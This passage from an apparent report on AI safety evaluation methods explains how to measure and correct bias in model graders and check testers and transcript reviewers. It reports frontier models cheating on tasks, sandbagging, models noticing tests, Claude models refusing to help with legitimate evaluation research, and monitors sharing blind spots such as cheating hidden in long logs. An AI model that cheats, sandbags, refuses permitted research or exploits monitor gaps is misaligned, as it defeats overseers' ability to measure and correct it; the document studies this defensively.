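*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health conversations, gives weaker evidence. It had GPT-4o-mini judge whether models acting as counsellors had said something harmful, then had a Gemini model judge the same replies. The two graders agreed about equally often on replies from GPT-3.5 and from Gemini 2.5, which the paper takes as a sign that graders favouring their own model family did not cause the results. But the agreement rate doesn't show which grader was lenient, or towards which models. For five of the eight counsellors, the graders agreed about as often as they would have by flipping coins, which is a bigger problem than any favouritism.

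A grader that is lenient towards a related model can make that model look safer or more dangerous, depending on what the test measures. Suppose a model complies with 200 of 1,000 dangerous requests. A grader that misses 15% of the compliant answers would report a misuse rate of 17%, while a more lenient one that misses 25% would report 15%, which makes the developer's safeguards look stronger. Now suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly in a test of dangerous knowledge. A grader that passes 5% of the wrong answers would report a score of 43%, while a more lenient one that passes 8% would report nearly 45%, which makes the model look more dangerous.

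Generous marks also raise the measured risk when the scale rates how useful a harmful answer is, as the one US AISI used in 2024 did. If an evaluator combined all three results into one safety score, the biases could partly cancel by luck.

The experiments suggest that graders have more room to favour their own output when judging whether advice would really help someone make a weapon, or whether an account of Taiwan repeats a party line, than when marking a short answer against detailed guidance. This bias is also more likely to distort comparisons between developers than measurements of one model over time with the same grader. Criteria that penalise dangerous content also need care, because graders on HealthBench were more lenient towards their own answers on negative criteria.

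But none of these studies had experts in biology or hacking label harmful answers and then tested whether a grader favoured those from its own model family. The safety part of PRIMEAPE is no substitute, because its annotators called 95% of the pairs a tie. Nor did the studies measure self-preference in helpful-only graders, or in graders reading the long transcripts that agents produce. The graders also mostly judged models of their own generation. A government testing an unreleased Claude or GPT model would often use the current version as its grader, and nobody yet knows how generously a model marks its own successor.

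## Measuring a grader's bias before relying on its scores

Bias varies with the task, the grader and the target, so an evaluator can't rely on estimates from published experiments. In *LLM judges on trial*, the UK AI Security Institute advises evaluators to check a grader on the specific task before relying on it. To do this, the evaluator draws a random sample of each target's answers, has experts mark them blind, and runs graders from at least two makers on the same answers. It then estimates each grader's bias, corrects the scores or replaces the grader, and repeats the check when a model changes.

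### Collecting the marks

The evaluator has to sample from all the answers the target produced, whether the grader would pass or fail them, and should cover as many questions as possible. A grader that misjudges one answer to a question will probably misjudge other answers to it, so 300 answers to 300 different questions provide much more information than five answers to each of 60 questions. If the grader's errors within a question have a correlation of 0.5, the 60 groups of five provide about as much information as 100 independent answers.

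The experts should use the same marking guide as the grader and see the answers in shuffled order, without knowing which target wrote them or what mark the grader gave. An expert who sees the grader's mark first may drift towards it, which makes the grader look more reliable than it is. Some labels also have to be kept out of tuning and used only to check the grader. In 2024, US AISI used the same 50 labels for both.

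Adding a grader from a second company helps to separate favouritism from an error that many models share. If a GPT grader overrates a Claude target as much as a Claude grader does, both are probably giving too much credit for some feature of the answers, such as their length, and switching to GPT won't help. When the two targets come from the same companies as the two graders, a third grader from an unrelated company makes favouritism easier to spot.

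*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) shows why agreement with experts is not enough to choose a grader. In the study, people marked models' proofs for problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and three model graders marked the same proofs using a marking scheme and a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 were far too generous, in one case inflating the score 22-fold. OpenAI's o4-mini came much closer to the human marks, but it also showed the largest measured favouritism, giving answers from OpenAI's models 41.3% more points. Claude 3.7 favoured OpenAI's models too, by 8.1%.

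### AISI's statistical framework

AISI's staff have published a method for estimating a grader's bias and the targets' performance in one analysis. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use a regression model for grades that have an order but may not be equally far apart, such as incorrect, partially correct and correct. The model assumes that a continuous score, φ, lies behind each grade, and that cutpoints c₁, c₂ and so on divide this hidden scale into grades. For mark number i:

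logit P(gradeᵢ ≤ j) = cⱼ − φᵢ

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), also called the log-odds. A higher φ makes higher grades more likely. The hidden score depends on who marked the answer and which target wrote it:

φᵢ = β₀ + β₁[graderᵢ] + β₂xᵢ + β₃[graderᵢ, targetᵢ]

The intercept, β₀, is the overall level of the marks. The grader term, β₁, has a value for each person or model that marks answers, and measures how generous that grader is to everyone. In the target term, xᵢ is +1 for one target and −1 for the other, so the difference in quality between them is 2β₂. The grader–target term, β₃, has a value for every combination of grader and target. It measures how much higher or lower a grader marks a particular target than the grader's usual generosity and the target's usual quality would predict, so favouritism would appear in this term.

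Take a grader A, a target a from its own family, an unrelated target b, and the human experts H. The own-family excess on the hidden scale is

(β₃[A, a] − β₃[A, b]) − (β₃[H, a] − β₃[H, b])

Dubois and colleagues look mainly at the first bracket. Also subtracting the experts' gap guards against mistaking a real difference in quality for favouritism.

The hidden scale has no natural units, so an evaluator has to convert the result back into grades. Suppose the cutpoints are −1 and 0.5, and an answer has a φ of 0.3. Under the statistical model, the answer has a 21% chance of being graded incorrect, 34% partially correct and 45% correct. If favouritism adds 0.3 to φ, the chance of being graded correct rises to about 52% and the chance of being graded incorrect falls to 17%.

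The framework can also include terms for answer length, question difficulty, or differences among human markers. It is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior assumption about each effect and returns a range of plausible values. The suggested priors for the grader–target terms are centred on zero, so when there are very few labels, they pull the estimate towards no favouritism.

Dubois and colleagues also describe a common convention that treats effects between −0.18 and 0.18 on the log-odds scale as too small to matter. For a target that passes about 60% of the time, an effect of 0.18 changes the pass rate by about four percentage points. That could decide whether a model stays under a safety limit, so an evaluator should set its own range based on the decision it has to make.

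The 2025 examples use only simulated data. They follow an invented researcher called Florence, who marks 100 answers and wonders whether she can trust her grader. Even in this simulation, the ranges for the effects that suggested favouritism partly overlapped, and Florence would have needed more data to be sure. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents the framework as a way to reduce a grader's biases as well as measure them. It still demonstrates the method on simulated examples, so AISI has not shown in this paper how well the framework detects favouritism in the marks from a real safety test.

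### How many answers the experts have to mark

With pass-or-fail marks, an evaluator can do the main calculation by hand. Suppose experts would pass 60% of the answers from each of two target models. Grader A passes 68% of the answers from the model in its own family and 61% of the answers from the other. Its pass rate is eight points too high for the first model and one point too high for the second, so the own-family excess is seven points.

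When the experts and the grader mark the same answers, each answer gives a difference: +1 if only the grader passed it, −1 if only the experts did, and 0 if they agreed. If they disagree on about 10% of answers, the variance of this difference is about 0.10 for each target. To have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point excess, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the evaluator needs the following number of answers per target:

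n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 + 0.10) / 0.07² ≈ 320

If the experts marked different answers from the grader, most of their effort would be wasted, because chance differences between the two samples would hide the bias. The experts would need to mark about 770 answers per target even if the evaluator knew the grader's pass rates exactly, and about 1,500 if the grader marked only as many answers as the experts.

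An expert spending five minutes on each answer would need about 53 hours to mark 320 answers from each of two targets. AISI's experts typically mark only 50 answers per question set. With 50 answers per target, an evaluator could reliably detect an own-family excess only if it were at least about 18 points, which is larger than most of the published effects. But pooling six question sets would give the evaluator 300 labels per target, nearly enough to detect an excess of seven points, if the bias is similar across the sets.

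### Correcting a score

Say the grader passes 68% of 5,000 answers from its relative, and the experts have marked a separate random sample of 320 from the same target. On those 320, the grader's pass rate is eight points above the experts'. The evaluator subtracts eight from 68 and reports 60%. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the corrected score:

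variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here p is the grader's pass rate, n the number of answers that only the grader marked, d the share of labelled answers on which the grader and experts disagree, b the grader's average bias, and m the number of labelled answers. The example gives 0.68 × 0.32 / 5,000 + (0.10 − 0.08²) / 320, or about 0.000336. Its square root is 1.83 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of ±3.6 points.

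Using the 320 expert labels alone would also give an estimate of about 60%, but with a margin of 5.4 points. Without a grader, the experts would have to mark about 710 answers to match the corrected score's precision. The biased grader therefore saves nearly 400 labels, or about 33 hours of expert time. Having the grader mark another 5,000 answers would barely narrow the margin, so a substantially more precise score would require more expert labels.

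A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader's marks less weight when they track the experts' poorly, and would reduce the margin here to about 3.4 points. An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, comes from medical testing. It uses the grader's sensitivity, the share of truly passing answers that it passes, and its specificity, the share of truly failing answers that it fails:

corrected rate = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

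In the example, this also gives 60%, but with a wider margin of about 4.4 points. This is consistent with a proof by Chen, Lu and colleagues that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the older method still works when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled sample and the test, provided that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Simple subtraction, by contrast, needs a labelled sample that represents the test. An evaluator that draws its sample at random from the target model's own answers meets that condition, so it can use subtraction, which is more precise.

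A poor grader can make the corrected result less precise than using the experts alone. A formula in Lee and colleagues' paper implies that a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both for the Rogan–Gladen correction to be more precise than using the same number of human labels directly. At 90%, the correction is more precise only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. The team tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

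*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the grader is no more accurate than the target, no correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. The savings found in practice were even smaller. Grader A avoids this limit because its marks are right 90% of the time and the target's answers only 60%. The limit may apply to a government that uses last year's model to grade this year's on hard questions without a detailed marking guide.

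Correcting for a grader's bias fixes the total score but not the individual marks. If the grader has wrongly passed 9% of the answers, the evaluator still doesn't know which ones, so it can't use the corrected score to pick out dangerous replies for closer study. An evaluator that needs reliable individual marks should replace a grader with that much error. It should also replace a grader whose bias varies widely between question sets, because each set would need its own correction and its own large sample.

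### Why each target needs its own correction

Calculating one correction from the combined labels for all targets may save expert time, but it doesn't remove a grader's favouritism towards one of them. In the example, grader A's average bias over the two targets is 4.5 points. Subtracting that from both scores gives 63.5% for its relative and 56.5% for the other model. These scores are right on average, but the relative still has the seven-point lead that came from favouritism.

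The Rogan–Gladen correction increases the false lead from seven points to nine if it uses grader A's average sensitivity and specificity to correct both models' scores. Grader A has a sensitivity of 98.3% and a specificity of 77.5% for its relative's answers, but 92.5% and 86.3% for the other model's.

| Method | Grader's own family | Other target | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
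| Grader A, uncorrected | 68% | 61% | 7 points |
| Separate correction for each target | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| One pooled subtraction | 63.5% | 56.5% | 7 points |
| One pooled Rogan–Gladen correction | 64.5% | 55.5% | 9.1 points |

The lead grows because the formula divides by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that marks at random. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction magnifies any mismatch between targets by 1/J, so the error is largest with weak graders. In one of the paper's simulations, where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the pooled correction gave a worse comparison than the raw marks.

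Fiedler also found the problem in real data. He had Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B grade answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the MMLU-Pro knowledge test. On biology, Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, while Gemma 4 31B's was 0.18 and 0.53. A pooled correction for biology put the wrong model ahead, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. Family preference can't fully explain this, because Mistral Large comes from an unrelated company and also had a lower J for Gemma's answers.

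Fiedler recommends comparing J across targets before sharing a correction, but warns that similar values don't prove sharing is safe. Grader A favours its relative, yet its J is 0.76 for the relative and 0.79 for the other model. The values are close because a lenient grader gains sensitivity as it loses specificity, and the two changes nearly cancel. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would reveal the favouritism.

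Correcting each target's marks separately removes the false lead but widens the margin of error. With 5,000 answers from each target, the raw marks show a seven-point lead with a margin of about two points, so an evaluator that trusted them would wrongly be confident that one target was better. The corrected difference is zero, with a margin of about five points.

Labels from several targets can still be useful if the statistical model lets the bias differ between them. A group at the National University of Singapore tested this with feedback that 14 models wrote on 366 faulty Python programs. The regression described in AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* used human labels for five of the models and reduced the largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best panel of graders. The labelling took about 200 hours. Feedback on student-sized programs is much easier to judge than a plan for a laboratory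 experiment, so the result may not hold for evaluations of dangerous knowledge.

### RAND's results on expert-level grading

These corrections are worth making only if models can mark specialist work reasonably well. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of instructing a grader on four sets of answers that people had already marked. One set, BioTAQ, has 48 questions about making bacteria that secrete superantigens, proteins that overstimulate the immune system. Three biologists with doctorates marked each answer.

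Putting the question, the answer and the experts' marking guide into one prompt was the simplest method, and it usually worked best. With this method, GPT-4.1's marks were off by an average of 12% of the scale on BioTAQ, 10% on HarmBench (the set of harmful requests) and 4% on records of agents trying to order DNA from a supplier. Having a model rewrite the guide, or software tune the prompt on artificial examples, often increased the error. On HarmBench, a rewritten guide raised GPT-4.1's error from 10% to 44%.

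Splitting a long guide into separate items helped some weaker graders. It cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on BioTAQ from 26% to 16%, but slightly raised GPT-4.1's. An evaluator should therefore test the prompt together with the grader that will use it.

RAND also asked three research assistants with little biology training to mark the BioTAQ answers. Their average error was 19% of the scale. GPT-4.1 did better, though the difference was not statistically significant in RAND's most cautious analysis. RAND estimated that marking with GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much. Labels from non-specialists may therefore be less accurate than the model's marks they are used to check.

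The study is less reassuring about grading frontier models. Mistral-7B, a small and now very old model, wrote the BioTAQ answers, and its mistakes are probably easier to spot than a frontier model's. The error figures also don't show whether the grader's scores were too high or too low. A grader that is 12% too high on half the answers and 12% too low on the rest has the same average error as one that is 12% too high on all of them, but only the second would inflate the total. Dev, Paskov and colleagues advise developers to check graders against experts before using them.

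Another RAND team has released free software for finding out what makes a grader unreliable. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) starts with marked answers and has a model alter them. Some changes should reverse the mark, such as turning a harmful reply into a harmless one. Others should not affect it, including paraphrases, extra blank lines and longer or shorter wording. The software also sends the grader exact duplicates to check whether it marks them the same way.

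None of the four graders tested was reliable on every benchmark. On FORTRESS, a test of misuse that threatens national security, graders gave the expected verdict on reversed answers only half the time on average. Changing the layout reduced reliability more than paraphrasing did on HarmBench and on a set of school essays, but not on FORTRESS. Each developer's models tend to lay out answers in their own way, so a grader that reacts to blank lines could favour one company's answers.

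These figures come from only ten original items per benchmark, so they are more useful for spotting possible problems than for ranking graders. Exact duplicates of the essays scored only 37.5% on the consistency test, about the same as essays with altered layout, so much of the apparent sensitivity to essay layout may be ordinary inconsistency.

### Rare events

Random samples work badly for very rare behaviour. Suppose a target sabotages one task in 1,000, and the grader catches 90% of the sabotage but wrongly flags 1% of honest work. Among 10,000 transcripts, it would catch nine of the ten real cases and raise about 100 false alarms. The measured sabotage rate would be 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect grader tends to overstate low rates and understate high ones.

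Expert labels can reveal the grader's false alarms but not its misses. A random sample of 320 transcripts would have a 73% chance of containing no sabotage, in which case the grader's sensitivity could not be measured. Finding none would show only that the true rate is probably below 0.9%. AISI's sabotage study had this problem because it had no confirmed case to tune its grader on.

The evaluator can instead create test cases by editing transcripts. RAND's software does this with transcripts in the format of Inspect, AISI's testing framework. One model plans edits to turn an acceptable transcript into a violation, another makes them, and a person reviews the result. Dev, Sloan and colleagues tried this on AgentHarm, editing 16 transcripts to contain violations and 16 to satisfy the marking guide.

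| Grader | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.5% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.3% | 6.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the 16 violations. With so few cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 14% to 56%, and the other graders' could be as high as 36%. The table therefore doesn't prove that Opus is worse. Combining the best three graders gave the same error rates as GPT-4o alone.

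Planted cases also bring more commercial models into the evaluation. GPT-4o edited the transcripts and then served as one of the graders. Its safeguards interfered with writing violations, and people had to rework 14 of the 16. The results show no sign that GPT-4o gained from grading its own edits, since Llama did equally well, but the inventory would need an extra line. A more basic worry is that planted sabotage may be clumsier than real sabotage, which would make the grader's measured sensitivity too high.

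### Experts who disagree, and graders who are better than them

Corrections treat the experts' marks as the truth, but experts make mistakes. Dubois and colleagues suggest first checking whether markers disagree at random or because some are consistently stricter. In one of their simulated examples, agreement between the markers was worse than chance, mostly because the people gave higher marks than the models. Agreement rose considerably once the analysis adjusted for each marker's usual generosity. In a real test, an evaluator that found one strict biologist and one lenient one could ask them to agree on what the marking guide means and mark the answers again. Random disagreement is harder to fix, and usually means the question or the guide is unclear.

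A grader that is better than the experts will look biased when measured against their labels. Suppose a grader never makes a mistake, 60% of answers are truly correct, and the experts mislabel 5% of both the correct and the incorrect answers. The grader will appear to pass 7% of the wrong answers and fail 3% of the right ones, because the experts' labels decide which answers count as wrong or right. The experts' own pass rate is 59%, so correcting for the grader's apparent bias would lower a true score of 60% to 59%. One point may not matter, but the error grows as questions approach the limit of what the experts know, and a government most wants to ask those questions.

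*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a method for correcting for mistakes in the experts' labels when their error rates are known. The method assumes that the experts and the grader err independently. That is doubtful for a fluent, plausible wrong answer, which could easily fool both. The correction would then treat their shared mistake as agreement.

An evaluator can learn more by sending disputed answers to a second group of experts, without telling them which mark came from a person. The group should also mark a random sample of the answers that the original graders agreed on, because re-examining only the disputes would miss mistakes that all the graders made. A physical or computer test can settle some questions. For example, running code is better evidence of whether it works than graders' opinions are.

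### Repeating the check

A new version of the grader needs a new check, even if the supplier describes the change as minor. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares graders within two model families, including four successive versions of MiniMax's M2 model. It tests how well each grader agrees with human marks, whether it changes its verdict when two answers swap places, whether it favours longer answers, and how the software handles replies it can't read. Software that silently records an unreadable reply as a fail could change a score even if the grader's judgement stays the same.

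If the evaluator has kept the old answers and expert labels, checking a new grader on all 640 answers from the example would cost about $5 at the prices used earlier and need no further expert time. The old labels become less useful each time someone adjusts a prompt to fit them, so the evaluator should keep some of them out of prompt tuning.

A new target takes more expert time because the experts have never seen its answers. The evaluator can reuse the grader and the guide, but it can't assume that the grader's bias will be the same, particularly if the target comes from the grader's own family. The experts need to grade a new random sample, which for a seven-point excess again means about 320 answers, or 27 hours of an expert's time. If the model is unreleased, they have to finish within the one or two weeks that AISI allows for its first tier of tests.

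## Checking the models that run tests and analyse results

An expert can re-mark a graded answer because the question, the answer and the mark are all on file. Mistakes by tester models and transcript reviewers are harder to find. If a tester never tries the attack that would have worked, the records look the same as they would for a target with no weakness. If a reviewer overlooks a transcript, a person could still read it, but nothing in the reviewer's output would prompt them to.

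CAISI's hijacking test of GLM-5.2 shows how much a result can depend on which attacks the tester tries. If CAISI had stopped after the published attacks and not searched for new ones, it would have reported that the model resisted every attempt.

### When two reviewers miss the same cases

Adding a second model to review transcripts helps much less if both models make the same mistakes. Suppose a set of transcripts contains 100 cases of cheating, each model misses 20 of them, and a person reads everything that either model flags. If the misses are independent, about four cases (20% of 20%) will be missed by both models. But some cases may be hard for any model, perhaps because the agent cheated in one line of a very long log. If both models miss the same 12 cases, the person never sees those 12. Testing each model separately wouldn't reveal this overlap, because each would still miss only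 20.

A measure called error consistency shows how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of cases in which the models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance if the models were independent. For models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, c_exp equals a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). Both reviewers in the example are right 80% of the time, so c_exp is 0.68. If their misses are independent, c_obs is also 0.68 and k is 0. If they share 12 misses, they are both right in 72 cases and both wrong in 12, so c_obs is 0.84 and k is 0.5.

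In a real test nobody knows that there are 100 cases, and the reviewers' agreement can mislead an evaluator who tries to estimate the total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by netting it twice, multiplying the two catches, and dividing by the number of fish caught both times. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80 cases have 64 in common, so the same method correctly gives 80 × 80 / 64 = 100. But the more misses the reviewers share, the fewer misses the method estimates. With 12 shared misses, they have 72 catches in common and the estimated total falls to 89. They have found 88 between them, so the evaluator would conclude that they had missed one case instead of 12.

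Real models do share mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapts error consistency to multiple-choice tests. Its measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. If one model puts 90% on option A and 10% on B, and another puts 80% on A and 20% on B, their agreement on that question is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. CAPA averages this agreement over all questions, then adjusts for chance with the same formula as error consistency.

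The team compared each of 130 models from a public leaderboard with similarly accurate models from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this. In another experiment, nine models graded written answers without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Choosing a grader or reviewer from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

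*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, against a third by chance. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard whose questions mostly have ten options, it was 42%, against 13% by chance.

On HELM, whether two models came from the same company was a poor guide to how often their errors matched. Sharing a company added about two points to the rate of matching errors, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added more than 13. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them. The Hugging Face results give more support to the usual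 advice to mix suppliers, because sharing a company and a base architecture added about 14 points there, while the same rise in accuracy added five.

Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and on some of them all 37 gave the same answer. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly will appear to make the same mistake.

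Multiple-choice questions are also very different from a 60,000-word transcript. Kim and colleagues found strongly correlated errors when 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, so the effect isn't limited to multiple-choice questions. But neither team measured how often two models overlook the same sabotage. Kim and colleagues advise checking each pairing of judge and target against known answers, and an evaluator with two transcript reviewers would also have to check those reviewers together.

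### How results change with the tester

A tester has more influence than a reviewer because it helps create the evidence. Petri is now a joint project of AISI's Red Team and the software group Meridian Labs, according to the group's *Inspect Petri*. Meridian Labs' user guide for the project, *Running Audits*, says that a weak tester is the most common cause of disappointing audits.

Published results give little evidence of how much the choice between two strong testers matters. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) comes closest to a comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each ran 181 scenarios against every target. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then scored all the transcripts, so GPT-5.1 judged some that it had helped to write. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored best. Anthropic reports each target's average over both testers and all three judges, which reduces the effect of any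 favouritism but also hides it. If Sonnet had found misconduct in 2% of its runs with a Claude target and GPT-5.1 in 8%, the average would be 5%, the same as if both had found it in 5%.

The release does show that a tester's conduct can change a result. Anthropic rewrote its scenarios to make them more realistic and added a filter that makes the tester redo implausible messages. Together these changes cut Claude targets' remarks about being tested by a median of 47%. Several targets also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Staff read the transcripts and found that some targets had missed the planted opportunities for misconduct, which now came later, in the middle of mundane material. This is a more likely explanation for the drop than better behaviour. A target that misses an opportunity gets the same good score as one that notices it and declines.

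Making tests more realistic doesn't always change their results. In a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, researchers gave the model running the tests real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Its transcripts then passed for real ones in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the rate at which the models being tested exploited loopholes in their tasks did not change significantly.

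Souly and colleagues raised a subtler problem with AISI's alignment case study. The tester may settle on an attempt only because it failed to notice that the target was suspicious. They think this doesn't matter much with current testers, which don't search hard enough for a suitable attempt.

For example, suppose the target voices suspicion in 40% of attempts, and the tester notices 80% of those remarks and starts again each time. The tester keeps an attempt only if the target voices no suspicion (60% of attempts) or the tester misses the remark (8%). So 8 in every 68 final attempts, about 12%, contain a suspicious remark that the tester missed. A scanner that misses the same remarks as the tester would report no suspicion in the final attempts. A scanner that also catches 80% of suspicious remarks, but whose mistakes are independent of the tester's, would report suspicion in about 9% of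 final attempts.

AISI did not name its scanner, so readers can't tell whether it was Sonnet 4.5, the model that ran the tests. AISI's average over all attempts, including abandoned ones, depends less on where the tester stopped.

Petri offers some protection against bad testing because its judge can score the audit as well as the target, for example on whether the tester failed or the audit got stuck in a loop. Meridian Labs advises users to look at these scores first and drop or rerun failed audits. Rerunning them is safer, because if one target makes the tester fail more often than another, dropping the failed audits removes more of the evidence about that target. Users should also choose a separate model for the realism filter, since by default the tester checks its own messages.

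### Models that write code, repair the test environment and draft the analysis

A coding assistant can affect an evaluation without interacting with the model being tested. Anthropic released a system card, or report, with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a section on evaluation integrity under time pressure, it disclosed that staff had used Opus 4.6, through Claude Code, to debug the software for the model's own evaluations. A critique called *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected to how much of the evaluation Opus 4.6 and other Claude models were doing.

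Nothing in the disclosure suggests that Opus 4.6 tampered with a test. An ordinary bug is much more likely than sabotage, but it can distort the results just as much. If a faulty repair made one task in ten impossible, a model that should have solved 60% of the tasks would solve about 54%. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the lower score would make the model look safer than it is.

Such faults are easy to miss because tests of agents depend on many pieces of software, as *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, 2025) points out. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes a hacking task that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve by misconfiguring it. The target tried so persistently to get round the problem that it set off a security alert. Researchers discovered only later that error messages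 in the AgentHarm benchmark displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the target that it was in a test.

AISI's staff use Claude models in their own work, and the case study describes two occasions when the models refused to help. Sonnet 4.5 would not format text for the study's scenarios because it objected to research that involved deception. In another project, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models being tested would report that they were in real use. Sonnet refused until the researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered, and Opus 4.5 Preview refused even then. Staff could see these refusals and work around them, but careless work from a model with the same objections would be much harder to spot. AISI looked for this kind of behaviour in its sabotage tests and found none.

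AISI's engineers have also used frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations, according to a case study AISI published in July 2026. In June 2026, it released an Engineering Playbook, which it says includes a software layer for auditing staff's calls to model providers. The playbook's announcement doesn't discuss models that write evaluation code, but if staff send their coding assistants' requests through this layer, the log would show which models had worked on a test and when.

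Code is easier to check than judgement. Before running the target, the evaluator can check that each task passes a known correct solution and fails a deliberately wrong one, then repeat both checks after every change. CAISI already has reference solutions for Cybench and SWE-bench, which it gives to its transcript reviewers as context. These checks would have caught AISI's impossible task, but not the revealing file path in AgentHarm, because those tasks still worked. A person should therefore also read any change that a model makes to the scoring code or to the text that the target sees, and the target should not make such changes.

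When a model drafts the analysis, the main danger is a plausible statement that the transcripts don't support. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe current practice at AISI, CAISI, the testing non-profit METR and other organisations. They encourage researchers to question a model about a batch of transcripts to get ideas, but say that rigorous conclusions need systematic statistics. Models sometimes claim that a transcript contains something it doesn't, or start doing the task in the transcript instead of analysing it. The paper recommends making the model cite the relevant lines. A person can check these citations quickly, which exposes invented evidence but not evidence that the model left out. The evaluator can also recalculate every published figure from the raw results with a program that a staff member has read.

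### Planted cases and unflagged transcripts

An evaluator can estimate how much a reviewing model misses by giving it transcripts in which people already know what happened. In its July study of cheating, AISI refined a reviewing model several times to reduce false alarms, then used this method to test it on cheating that people had found by hand. All five models in the study tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

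AISI calls its rates lower bounds, but its post doesn't give the reviewer's estimated miss rate, which readers would need to correct those figures. If the reviewer missed a fifth of the cases and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's true rate would be 14.1% / 0.8, or about 17.6%. Cheating that people have already found is probably more obvious than the rest, so a reviewer may do worse on undiscovered cases. Some planted cases should include written reasoning from the agent that looks innocent, because AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

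A reviewer that catches all 30 planted cases could still be missing nearly 10% of similar ones, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a miss rate of 5% or more takes about 60 planted cases, all of them caught.

To check a model that runs tests, the evaluator needs a target model with a known fault. Anthropic suggests trying new scenarios on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. If the tester can't elicit misconduct from a model known for it, its failure to find any in a new model is weak evidence that there is none. AISI has used a more demanding version, an auditing game, in which one team hides a behaviour in some models and another team tries to find it. In 2025 it used such a game to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. A tester that finds every planted fault may still miss one that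 nobody thought to plant.

A second testing model from a different developer is most useful when it finds a problem, because the evaluator can then read the transcript. If neither model finds a problem, the evidence that the target is safe is somewhat stronger than it would be with one testing model. How much stronger depends on how many attacks neither model tried, which the studies of shared errors did not measure.

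People also have to read some of the transcripts that the reviewer passed. Dubois and colleagues recommend this for any scanner that reports only what it detects, and prefer readers who don't know the scanner's verdict. In their worked example, the scanner looked for refusals in hacking tests. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals that were worded differently, so the team used a model instead and checked it on 400 labelled runs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of refusals found, was 0.998 out of 1. The paper calls GPT-5 the scanner but then credits this score to Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model achieved it. Refusals are also usually much easier to spot than sabotage.

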